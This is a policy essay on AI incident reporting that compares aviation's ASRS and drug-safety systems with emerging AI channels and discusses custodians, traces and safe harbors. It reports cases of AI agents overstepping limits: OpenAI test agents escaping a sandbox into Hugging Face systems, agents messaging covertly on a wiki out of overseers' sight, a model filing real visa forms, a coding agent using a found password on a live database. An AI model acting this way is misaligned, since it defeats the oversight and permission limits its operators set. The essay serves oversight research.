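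Anyone may report to a public database. The AI Incident Database, inspired by aviation's databases, accepts links to published reports through a web form, and its editors review them. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly from the news and trade press, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Since 2023 the editors have tried to add statements from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Critics cited in the paper say press reports usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same mistake. The database also depends on journalists finding an event interesting. They would cover an agent that wiped a hospital's records, but probably not one that asked for approval 10% less often than in its last release.

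| Channel | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | Deadline | Source for the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | act legal; The Next Web |
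| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, sooner if somebody is in imminent danger | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Cybersecurity Law Report |
| SAFE (draft) | Members, including firms that deploy AI | Unauthorized access, breach of confidential information, continued probing, certain near misses | The exchange and affected organizations | 4 business days for a confidential report, 30 days for a public one where appropriate, 90 days for an update on repairs | Axios |
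| AI Incident Database | Anybody | Published report of harm or near harm | The database's editors | None | – |

Developers also share some information voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among those that have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how the agreement works. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains six reports and the company's rules for disclosing misbehavior by its models. Because OpenAI sets these rules itself, it can change them at any time.

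### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was using the agents, so no user could have reported them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw warning signs in late May. An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or realize how significant the messages were. The tests resumed after repairs.

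Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the discovery to earlier that week. By July 16 the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and made its role public on July 21. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when the two teams made contact.

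OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points to two limits in the law. The intrusion had not killed or injured anybody or caused catastrophic harm, and it happened during a kind of safety evaluation that the law excludes. Drug law is stricter about testing and requires a company running a clinical trial in the United States to report serious, unexpected reactions that it suspects the drug caused, even before the drug is on sale.

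OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. One source of doubt is that Article 55 applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it never released. But OpenAI also named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not describe as unreleased, so that argument does not settle the whole case. The AI Office later decided that the documents it had received voluntarily were insufficient and sent OpenAI a formal request for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office also questioned Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under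 human direction* that lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

SAFE's triggers would clearly have covered the intrusion, but the alliance did not publish its draft until August 4. Its deadline of four business days would not have made OpenAI disclose the intrusion sooner. Counted from July 20, the deadline would have been July 24, and OpenAI went public on July 21. The delay came earlier, in the nearly eight weeks between the first signs and the day staff connected the activity with Hugging Face. A shorter deadline does not help when the people responsible for reporting do not yet know what their colleagues have seen. Drug regulators partly address this problem by starting a company's 15-day reporting period when anyone on its staff receives the minimum information for a valid case, even if the safety department has not heard about it. A similar rule for AI would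 give developers a reason to pass such observations up the organization quickly, provided that near misses were reportable.

The incident also shows a problem with requiring AI reports to name a suspect product, as drug reports must. On July 16 Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but did not know which model had taken them. An AI reporting system should accept a report like that and try to identify the product afterwards.

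In another OpenAI incident, outside researchers discovered that the company's agents had spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki, in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web reports that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it. OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. In both cases, the agents had left evidence on someone else's property. Outsiders are much less likely to notice an agent that oversteps inside its own user's folders.

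### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Make developers report near misses as well as harm.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
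4. Make it easier to identify which agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbor arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Together, the first two would probably have made the Hugging Face incident reportable in California. With better identification of agents, Hugging Face might have known whom to call several days sooner. Data preservation is the most useful of the seven for drift, because someone who suspects a change in the fifth release can compare its traces with those from the first, if the developer has kept them.

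*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines reporting in health care, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in health care had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while the US government was moving toward mandatory reporting in cybersecurity. CSET therefore recommends a national framework that combines three kinds of reporting. Organizations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to submit what they found. All three would use a standard classification, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

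Three open channels would add to the high volume of reports that Wei and Heim warn about. That is a reason to sort reports well and perhaps to collect some of the data automatically, as CSET suggests, but it doesn't justify holding volunteers to the same threshold as developers. Aviation incident reporting gets much of its value from letting pilots report problems such as a confusing chart, which no airline would have to report to the NTSB. California and New York have given the public a channel but limited it to events that developers must report anyway, so its main use will be to catch developers that fail to report.

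### Who is the pilot?

Wei and Heim list companies, users, victims and others with knowledge of an incident as possible reporters. None of them exactly matches a pilot or a doctor. A pilot is a trained professional who operates the aircraft and can tell when something departs from routine. A doctor sees many patients on the same drug and can compare them with patients on other drugs.

Users operate an AI agent much as a pilot operates an aircraft, but when it comes to reporting problems they are often more like patients. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a test knows best what she asked for, so she is well placed to report that the agent ignored an instruction to stop. But she sees only her own sessions, and she hasn't been trained to notice changes in behavior, such as when the agent stops asking before it installs software.

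A firm that deploys the agent is closer to the doctor. Suppose a company has 300 programmers using the imaginary coding agent. Its administrators install the fifth release on a Monday, and by Friday they notice that far more finished code is reaching the shared repository without approval. They know when the upgrade happened and whether anybody changed the settings that week, so they can reasonably guess whether the product or the company caused the change. But they also have reasons not to report the change, especially if a manager had switched off the approval prompts. Of the channels in the table, only SAFE would require the firm to report anything, and only if it had joined.

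The developer's staff can see the most, because they may have figures from every customer and every release. They resemble a drug company's safety scientists, and sometimes the pilot. Much like United's crew, the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behavior in May had a warning that did not reach everybody who needed it. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI has since introduced a process for raising safety issues internally. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers (California Legislature). But an engineer mildly worried about falling approval rates is not a whistleblower and hardly has a critical safety incident to report. No channel in the table is designed to take that worry outside the company, as the ASRS would for a pilot.

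Developers should have the main duty to report drift, since they write the label and usually hold the traces. They should report departures from the label and any marked change in how often their agents ask for approval, without waiting for a complaint. Users, deploying firms, staff and bystanders should be free to report anything that looks like unrequested autonomy. This works less well when a customer runs an agent on its own servers, particularly if the agent uses a model that anybody can download. The developer may then see no traces, and the deploying firm may be the only one able to notice a change. A large firm in that position should take on the reporting duty.

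## Who holds the reports and examines them

Less than four months after starting its reporting program in 1975, the FAA agreed to let NASA handle the reports. The FAA explains in its circular on the program that it expected more people to report if the agency could not identify the reporter or anyone else involved. A pilot who has flown into the wrong airspace has little reason to describe the mistake to the agency that can suspend his license.

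### What makes NASA neutral

NASA holds and studies the reports as a neutral custodian. It can't fine pilots or ground airlines, and it doesn't profit from selling tickets or airplanes. In a written agreement, last updated in 1999, the FAA promises not to seek the reports, and NASA promises not to reveal anybody's identity to the FAA, except in cases of accidents and crimes. An advisory committee drawn from the aviation community, including NASA, the FAA and the NTSB, meets periodically to judge how well the system works.

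The separation also helps when the problem lies with the FAA, which runs most American air traffic control. Counts in NASA's program briefing show that about a fifth of the alerts the ASRS issued between 2014 and 2023 concerned air traffic control procedures, operations or equipment. Wei and Heim point out that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. NASA has less to lose from such reports than the FAA does.

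NASA isn't fully independent of the FAA. The FAA pays for the ASRS, sits on its advisory committee, and made about a quarter of the database search requests that its staff handled between 2014 and 2023. An FAA administrator who disliked the findings could try to cut the system's budget. But funding the system doesn't entitle the FAA to see reporters' names, and pilots need that protection before they write down a mistake.

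### From the mailbox to the database

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's license, describes his own ASRS report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying in California when a controller told him to remain clear of Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. Another radio call drowned out the crucial words. Accascina thought he had heard "you are cleared" and flew through a corner of it. Nothing came of it, but the same misunderstanding could be dangerous on a busier day.

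Two analysts screen a report within five working days of its arrival, give it a broad category and decide how to handle it. If a controller has also reported the event, the staff combine the two accounts into one record so that one event isn't mistaken for two.

The ASRS keeps that category for every report, but analysts select only some reports for detailed coding. An analyst who telephoned Accascina about his report might have asked exactly what he heard and how busy the frequency was. After a final check of the coding, the record enters the public database and staff destroy the original report, including any electronic copy.

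The ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, compared with about 400 a month in its early days. Two analysts screen each report, which amounts to more than 800 readings per working day. Annual intake fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the number of reports partly reflects how much people fly.

The analysts have more than 600 years of aviation experience between them. This matters because someone who has never used a crowded radio frequency might see only carelessness in Accascina's report. A system for AI agents would need analysts who have built or run agents, and they are expensive to hire.

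Selecting which reports to code in detail can make gradual change harder to track. NASA's newsletter describes the public database as the home of "the most engaging, pertinent reports". Those criteria work well for choosing lessons for pilots, but an analyst who applied them to agent reports would probably pass over one about a coding agent that tidied forty files nobody asked it to touch. Hundreds of dull reports like that could be the first evidence of autonomy drift, so an AI custodian should code a random sample of its reports as well as the striking ones. Software could do some of the first screening, although a model made by the developer under review would be an awkward choice.

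### Drug reports stay closer to the industry

Drug companies hold many of the reports about their own products. The ASRS's rules would not allow this, but it reflects where people take their complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had reported a problem with a product had gone to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency only 10% of the time. Regulators therefore rely on drug companies to collect and assess the reports, and inspectors check that the companies do.

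The inspections are necessary because a company can hold safety reports for years without examining them properly. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a support program for American patients without assessing whether they described possible drug reactions. The reports included 15,161 deaths, and nobody yet knew how many of those patients had died of their illness. The agency concluded the following year that these reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for any of the drugs.

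The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden keeps VigiBase, the WHO program's global database, which holds more than 40 million reports. The centre, an independent nonprofit foundation, has run the technical side of the program since 1978. It can warn national authorities about a pattern but can't take a drug off the market. Its staff can't phone a patient the way an ASRS analyst can phone a pilot, because they must go through the country that sent the report. Much of the centre's income comes from licensing a dictionary of medicines, which drug companies use to code their data. The centre therefore depends on the industry for money, but that money comes from many customers buying something they need.

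Regulators and companies can hold drug-safety reports largely because the reports usually don't expose the people who file them. A doctor who reports a rash is usually describing a fault in somebody else's product, and the drug regulator has no power over her medical license. A pilot who writes to the ASRS, however, is often describing his own mistake. Reports about AI agents would include both kinds. A programmer who complains that an agent ignored her is reporting a problem with somebody else's product, but an administrator who admits to turning off the approval prompts is reporting his own conduct and has much more need of a neutral party to hold the report.

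### Judging a single case

Whoever holds a drug report has to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. For example, a patient might break out in blisters a week after starting a new tablet. If the blisters had appeared before the first dose, the tablet couldn't have caused them. A week is a plausible delay for many skin reactions, so the reviewer looks for other explanations, such as an infection or a second medicine she started at about the same time.

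The reviewer also wants to know what happened when she stopped taking the tablets, a step drug-safety specialists call a dechallenge. Blisters that heal soon afterward point toward the drug, although many rashes would have healed anyway. If she takes the tablets again and the blisters return, specialists call it a positive rechallenge, which is much stronger evidence. Doctors seldom try this deliberately after a severe reaction, because a second one could kill the patient. It happens more often by accident, when someone restarts a medicine without knowing it was suspected.

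The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, turns such questions into a score. The patient gets 2 points because the blisters followed the drug, 1 because they healed after she stopped, 2 because her doctor found no other likely cause, and 1 because the doctor saw the blisters himself. Her total of 6 makes the drug a "probable" cause, a label that covers scores from 5 to 8. If she also had an infection that could explain the blisters, she would lose a point instead of gaining 2, and her total of 3 would make the drug only a "possible" cause. If the blisters had returned when she took the drug again, the original 6 would rise to 8, one short of "definite".

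The scale makes reviewers more consistent, but the points are fairly arbitrary and a score of 6 doesn't mean any particular probability. The questions are more useful than the arithmetic, and they carry over well to AI agents:

| Question about the patient | Question about the agent | What a trace can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction follow the first dose? | Did the behavior begin with the new release? | The release number and the time of each action |
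| Could an illness or another drug explain it? | Could the settings, the user's instructions or a malicious web page explain it? | The instructions, approvals and outside text that the agent received |
| Did it stop when she stopped the drug? | Does it stop when the previous release is back in place? | A starting point for running the task again |
| Did it return when she resumed the drug? | Does it return with the new release? | The same starting point |

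### Running the agent again

An investigator can repeat the last two tests on an agent as often as the budget allows, whereas no doctor could stop and restart a drug 100 times in one patient. The coding agent in the invented example found a password in a settings file and used it to log in to a live customer database. To test it, the investigator could build a copy of the project with fake customer data, give the agent the same request and settings, and run the task 100 times on each of two releases. If the agent logged in 12 times under the fifth release and once under the fourth, something that changed between the releases would very probably be responsible, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one comparison in a hundred.

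An investigator would learn very little from one replay. If the agent logs in on 12% of runs, a single run will miss the behavior 88% of the time, and it takes about 25 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random and because websites and other tools may return something different each time. Even opening one file before another can change the rest of a run. A developer could therefore test a customer's complaint twice, honestly report that it couldn't reproduce the problem, and miss that the problem affects thousands of other customers.

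The old release also has to be available. Developers retire and replace models, sometimes within months. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That helps, but an agent also includes the standing instructions, tools and approval settings around the model, and drift can start in any of them. To allow a fair comparison, a developer would have to keep the whole release in working order.

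Replays can also do damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave a model a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications during the tests, and the department processed none of them. An investigator replaying a case like that would need to cut the agent off from live systems. But an agent that can't reach the real website may do something else, and then the replay no longer matches the original event.

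Traces can help establish which agent was responsible. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores recalls that a team at Alibaba mistook suspicious network activity for an ordinary security incident. They identified their own agent as the source only after matching firewall timestamps with the agent's training traces.

Traces are less useful for showing what people meant. A recording of Accascina's radio frequency would have captured the overlapping calls, but only he could say which instruction he thought he had heard. Similarly, a trace may show that a user approved a command without showing whether she read it. If she didn't read it because it was her fortieth approval request that morning, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the product's safeguards had worked. The ASRS's telephone calls are therefore worth copying even where a complete trace exists.

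### Keeping the trace or destroying it

The ASRS destroys its original reports to protect the people who sent them, whereas current proposals for AI call for keeping the evidence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, includes collecting and retaining evidence among ten voluntary practices for developers. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.) According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agent did. Axios reports that SAFE, the industry's draft exchange, would have members preserve prompts, identities, permissions and credentials along with the traces.

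An agent's trace contains much of what an ASRS analyst would remove or destroy. It may include a customer's source code, passwords and private messages, and deleting her name wouldn't hide which company's billing program the agent was repairing. The trace can also become evidence against the person or company that supplied it. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what failed, and of what the engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

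Destroying traces as soon as an analyst has coded them would also be a problem, because nobody could rerun the task or check a disputed code. If investigators thought of a new question after the sixth release, they couldn't use the fifth release's traces to answer it.

Aviation avoids the conflict by leaving flight recorders to accident investigators and confidential accounts to the ASRS. A reporting system for AI could divide its records similarly. The developer or customer that already has a trace would have to preserve it for a fixed period. The custodian would obtain a copy, run its replays, keep the coded results and delete the copy. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of the trace, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anybody later altered the original.

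A developer could discover which customer had complained by computing fingerprints for all its traces and comparing them with a published one. The custodian should therefore keep the fingerprints secret and delete them when the preservation period ends.

An artificial version of the case may be the most valuable thing to keep for studying drift. The investigator could rebuild the billing program with invented customers and a harmless password, then run the same task on every new release. The rebuilt version would contain nobody's data, so the custodian could keep it indefinitely and publish the results, though publishing the task itself would let developers train their agents to pass it. The Linux Foundation suggests that SAFE might publish reusable tests based on incidents. Such tests would probably reveal more about drift than an archive of old traces.

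### The case for an industry alliance

Some AI developers have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. The forum therefore set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, and tested them among six member companies. Members may discuss capabilities that include a model's capacity for autonomy, but they may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes.

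The forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge them. Its narrow scope probably encourages frankness, but it also excludes most evidence of drift, because a product can start requesting fewer approvals without any change in the model's capabilities. The forum does recommend voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings below the threshold for mandatory reporting, and drift would fit there if members agreed to include it.

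SAFE would include a wider group, such as firms that deploy agents, cloud providers and independent researchers. The Linux Foundation promises independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Accascina supports the project but objects that it has no equivalent of NASA. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the proposal mentions no international public institution. He expects a system built by organizations close to the leading AI markets to reflect their concerns and vocabulary, even if everyone involved means well.

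The ban on control by a single vendor doesn't fully answer him. It would stop Nvidia or Cisco from taking over SAFE, but the members could still settle on a definition of "incident" that suited all of them. They could easily leave out a gradual fall in approval requests, since customers often like it and nobody has broken into anything.

Accascina compares SAFE with ICANN, the private body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, which grew out of a process the US government began in 1998. He thinks leaving the work to the private sector was sensible, but the founders wrongly assumed that they could add international legitimacy later, and doing so took until 2016. He fears that SAFE's categories and working relationships will likewise have become fixed by the end of its pilot phase. He therefore wants public-interest institutions such as the OECD to help shape the categories now,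 without a veto or access to confidential reports.

Accascina also asks who would decide what SAFE publishes. A company might call a report too dangerous to release when it was merely embarrassing. His rule is to keep reports confidential and make the lessons public, with narrow, documented and temporary exceptions that somebody else can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it wouldn't make the final decision.

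Accascina still does not want the industry to wait for governments. He credits private organizations with speed, technical competence and some independence from government, and notes that SAFE appeared a week after its alliance formed. Flores, the reader who recalled the Alibaba case, objects that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, whereas a body that relies on AI developers to volunteer evidence has no comparable leverage. Accascina calls this a very good point and replies that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

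A common record is worth having, but it would have large gaps. Hugging Face helped draft SAFE, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but OpenAI is outside the alliance. After an intrusion like the one in July 2026, the victim would be in one industry body and the developer in another. The exchange also may not start soon, since in early September the website that hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

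### Regulators, institutes and nonprofits

A regulator has leverage that SAFE lacks, such as the power the AI Office used in its formal request to OpenAI. Wei and Heim cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators improves product safety. But the same powers would discourage a company's engineers from reporting their own mistakes, so a regulator is better suited to complaints about products than to reports of this kind.

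Reporters also need to know where to send their reports. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The US Coast Guard runs a National Response Center that takes reports of ecological damage, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then forwards each to the right agency. An AI reporting system could also have a single point of contact, no matter who ends up holding the reports.

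Among American government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the closest to NASA's position. It develops standards, doesn't punish AI companies, and has a center that works on advanced AI. The October guidance invites developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This definition improves on California's harm-based rules because it includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but it wouldn't cover a developer that kept loosening the limits.

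The guidance also differs greatly from the FAA's agreement with NASA. Sharing is voluntary, and the main audience is organizations that train or test agents. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and Hoefer reports that the White House has put an under secretary of war in charge of designing a separate process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. A large developer may be comfortable with that, but a programmer whose trace contains her employer's source code could reasonably hesitate to share it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for further work.

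A nonprofit could be more independent, and Uppsala shows that one can manage reports on a global scale, but getting the information is difficult. Wei and Heim write that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas a database of dam incidents draws on federal programs, engineers and private collections. The access that companies grant voluntarily can also be narrow. OpenAI allowed the evaluation group METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI says that the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered.

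Nonprofits have a better claim to hold the reports where no single company is responsible. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standardized reports to everyone affected by a flaw. According to the paper, many researchers currently tell nobody or only one developer, even when other companies' products have the same flaw. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models, which people can download and run themselves. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Large developers might not see the traces from an agent built on one of these models.

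| Possible holder | Independence | Skill | Access to traces and old releases | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alliance | Weak, because members' own products are under study | Strong | Good among members, poor elsewhere | Probably members |
| Regulator | Strong toward the industry, but it can punish reporters | Depends on hiring | Strongest, if the law lets it demand evidence | Public money |
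| Government AI institute | No power to punish, but open to political pressure | Strong in testing | Voluntary unless the law changes | Public money |
| Nonprofit | Potentially strong | Varies widely | Weak unless law or contract provides it | Donations, fees or a levy |

CSET recommends an independent external body and leaves open whether it should be a government agency, a professional association or something else. In the United States, NIST's center looks like the best starting point. It would need a written agreement barring regulators, prosecutors and the intelligence agencies from its confidential reports, with narrow exceptions like those for accidents and crimes in aviation. Congress would also have to give it the right to borrow traces and run old releases, because relying on volunteers, as NASA does, wouldn't provide either. In the EU, where the AI Office is the regulator, an independent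 foundation like Uppsala's would fit better.

A levy on developers, proportional to how much customers use their agents, could pay for either body. The government should collect the money so that a developer unhappy with the findings can't withhold its share. Industry alliances could keep exchanging urgent security information, and regulators could keep receiving mandatory reports. But neither should be the only place an engineer can report that her team's product has begun requesting approval less often.

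## Confidentiality and protection from punishment

A pilot who reports his own mistake to the ASRS gets three separate protections. NASA keeps his identity secret, the FAA can't use the report as evidence against him, and if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it often waives the fine or suspension. People who ask for a safe harbor for AI incident reports could want any of these, and some are much riskier to grant than others.

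### What the ASRS promises a pilot

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, flies into airspace he needed permission to enter, and files a report with NASA. NASA stamps the date and time on the strip of the form that carries his name, returns the strip to him, and keeps no copy. According to the FAA's current circular, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

Confidentiality doesn't protect the pilot if a controller saw him on radar, because the FAA can build its case from the radar record. Under 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA can't use his report or any information derived from it in an enforcement action, but the radar record is independent of the report. He therefore needs the waiver of sanction, which he claims by showing the FAA his stamped strip. The strip proves that he filed a report, so showing it also identifies him as the reporter.

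The FAA will then impose no fine or suspension, provided that:

1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
3. the FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
4. he can prove that he sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

Crimes and accidents fall outside all three protections. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA with names attached. It also passes on reports of accidents with names attached, and the ban on using reports as evidence doesn't apply to either kind.

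Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still officially find that the pilot broke the rules, and that finding disqualifies the pilot from another waiver for the next five years. This keeps careless pilots from repeatedly avoiding suspension by filing reports, while careful pilots will rarely need a second waiver.

"Inadvertent" also covers less than pilots tend to expect. *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article by one of its lawyers, describes a pilot who suspected that his transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar, was faulty. He asked the control tower to check it, but the tower had no equipment for that. He took off anyway and transmitted the wrong code in restricted airspace around Washington. The NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, accepted that he did not seem to have done this deliberately, but still refused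 him the waiver because he had chosen to fly despite his suspicion. The FAA has even argued that a pilot who skips the preflight briefing and then enters closed airspace has made a deliberate choice.

Many of the people who could explain autonomy drift are in that pilot's position. An administrator who turns off a coding agent's approval prompts to meet a deadline does it on purpose, even if she never imagined that the agent would then log in to a customer database. The FAA's wording might leave her without protection, although her report would show that the change in autonomy came from the settings and not from the product. An AI waiver should therefore depend on whether she intended the agent's behavior, not on whether she intended to change the setting that allowed it.

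### How the terms changed

The FAA's first offer to pilots, in 1975, was more generous than its later one but harder to believe. The FAA promised to waive discipline for everyone involved in an incident if any one of them reported it within five days, so a co-pilot could describe his captain's mistake without getting the captain suspended. However, reports went to the FAA itself, and the form asked whether the sender wanted anonymity "to the extent permitted by law".

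When NASA took over in 1976, the FAA kept that broad waiver and added a way to check whether it applied. For 45 days, NASA held a record of each incident's date, time and place, without names, and the FAA could ask whether anyone had reported a particular incident. If the FAA did not ask, the waiver applied anyway.

| Year | Who received reports | Whom the waiver covered | Time to report | What ruled out the waiver |
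|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | FAA | Everyone involved | 5 days | Accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence, willful misconduct |
| 1976 | NASA | Everyone involved | 5 days, or notice within 5 and a full report within 15 | Accidents and crimes; the FAA could also punish recklessness, gross negligence and willful misconduct on evidence from elsewhere |
| 1979 | NASA | The person who reported | 10 days | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, incompetence, any violation found since the program began |
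| 1985 | NASA | The person who reported | 10 days | As in 1979, but counting only violations in the previous five years |
| 2011 onward | NASA | The person who reported | 10 days from when the person knew or should have known | As in 1985 |

The large change came in 1979, when Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, announced that he would abolish what he called "blanket immunity" (Eisenbraun 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). He had figures showing that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought little would be lost if the reports stopped, since the FAA already knew about most of the problems they described.

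Pilots' and controllers' groups objected, as did John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA. Burton calculated that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days, a delay the waiver did not cause. In another 40% he found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures. The ASRS's managers examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175 of them. The waiver didn't apply in 21 of those cases, but FAA staff seemed not to know that.

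Bond compromised by keeping the waiver but limiting it to the person who reported, and the FAA wrote the ban on using reports as evidence into its regulations. Six years later, the FAA stopped counting violations more than five years old. Martin, who advises AOPA members, explains that the 2011 circular started the 10-day reporting period when the person knew or should have known of the problem.

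Reporting fell by about a sixth after the waiver was narrowed to cover only the person reporting, from about 5,400 reports a year to 4,400. These rates are based on the circulars' rough totals of 17,000 reports by June 1979 and 42,000 by February 1985. The narrower waiver may not explain the whole fall, because air traffic controllers had been sending 44.5% of the reports and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 controllers for striking in 1981. In the long run the narrower terms clearly didn't ruin the system, which now receives more reports in a month than it then did in a year.

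Older evidence suggests that removing protection altogether would have been more damaging. From 1968 to 1971 the FAA collected reports of near collisions, at first promising immunity to the people who filed them. It withdrew the promise after about a year, the number of reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the program. But many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or withheld the data they gave it, so the loss of immunity may not have been the only reason they stopped reporting.

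Eisenbraun credits immunity for a roughly tenfold rise in reports when NASA's system began. The FAA had offered almost the same waiver a year earlier, when it ran the program itself, and received very few reports. That comparison makes me less cautious about the number. The main difference in 1976 was that NASA, rather than the FAA, held the reporters' names.

 Secrecy in the hands of a trusted body therefore probably explains more of the rise than the waiver does.

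### Protection for companies in aviation

Rules separate from the ASRS also protect aviation companies. On October 28, 2026, the FAA finalized an order on information that its industry partners share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry partnership. The order generally exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). It covers safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about how members have carried out recommended improvements. The protection can last indefinitely.

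The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) argues that companies would hesitate to share an early warning if a newspaper could request it, and that the warning might be incomplete or wrong until the team had checked it. The order does not protect information about possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse. The proposal also excluded from protection any information that showed a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility", a category so broad that a company could hardly be sure in advance what was safe to share.

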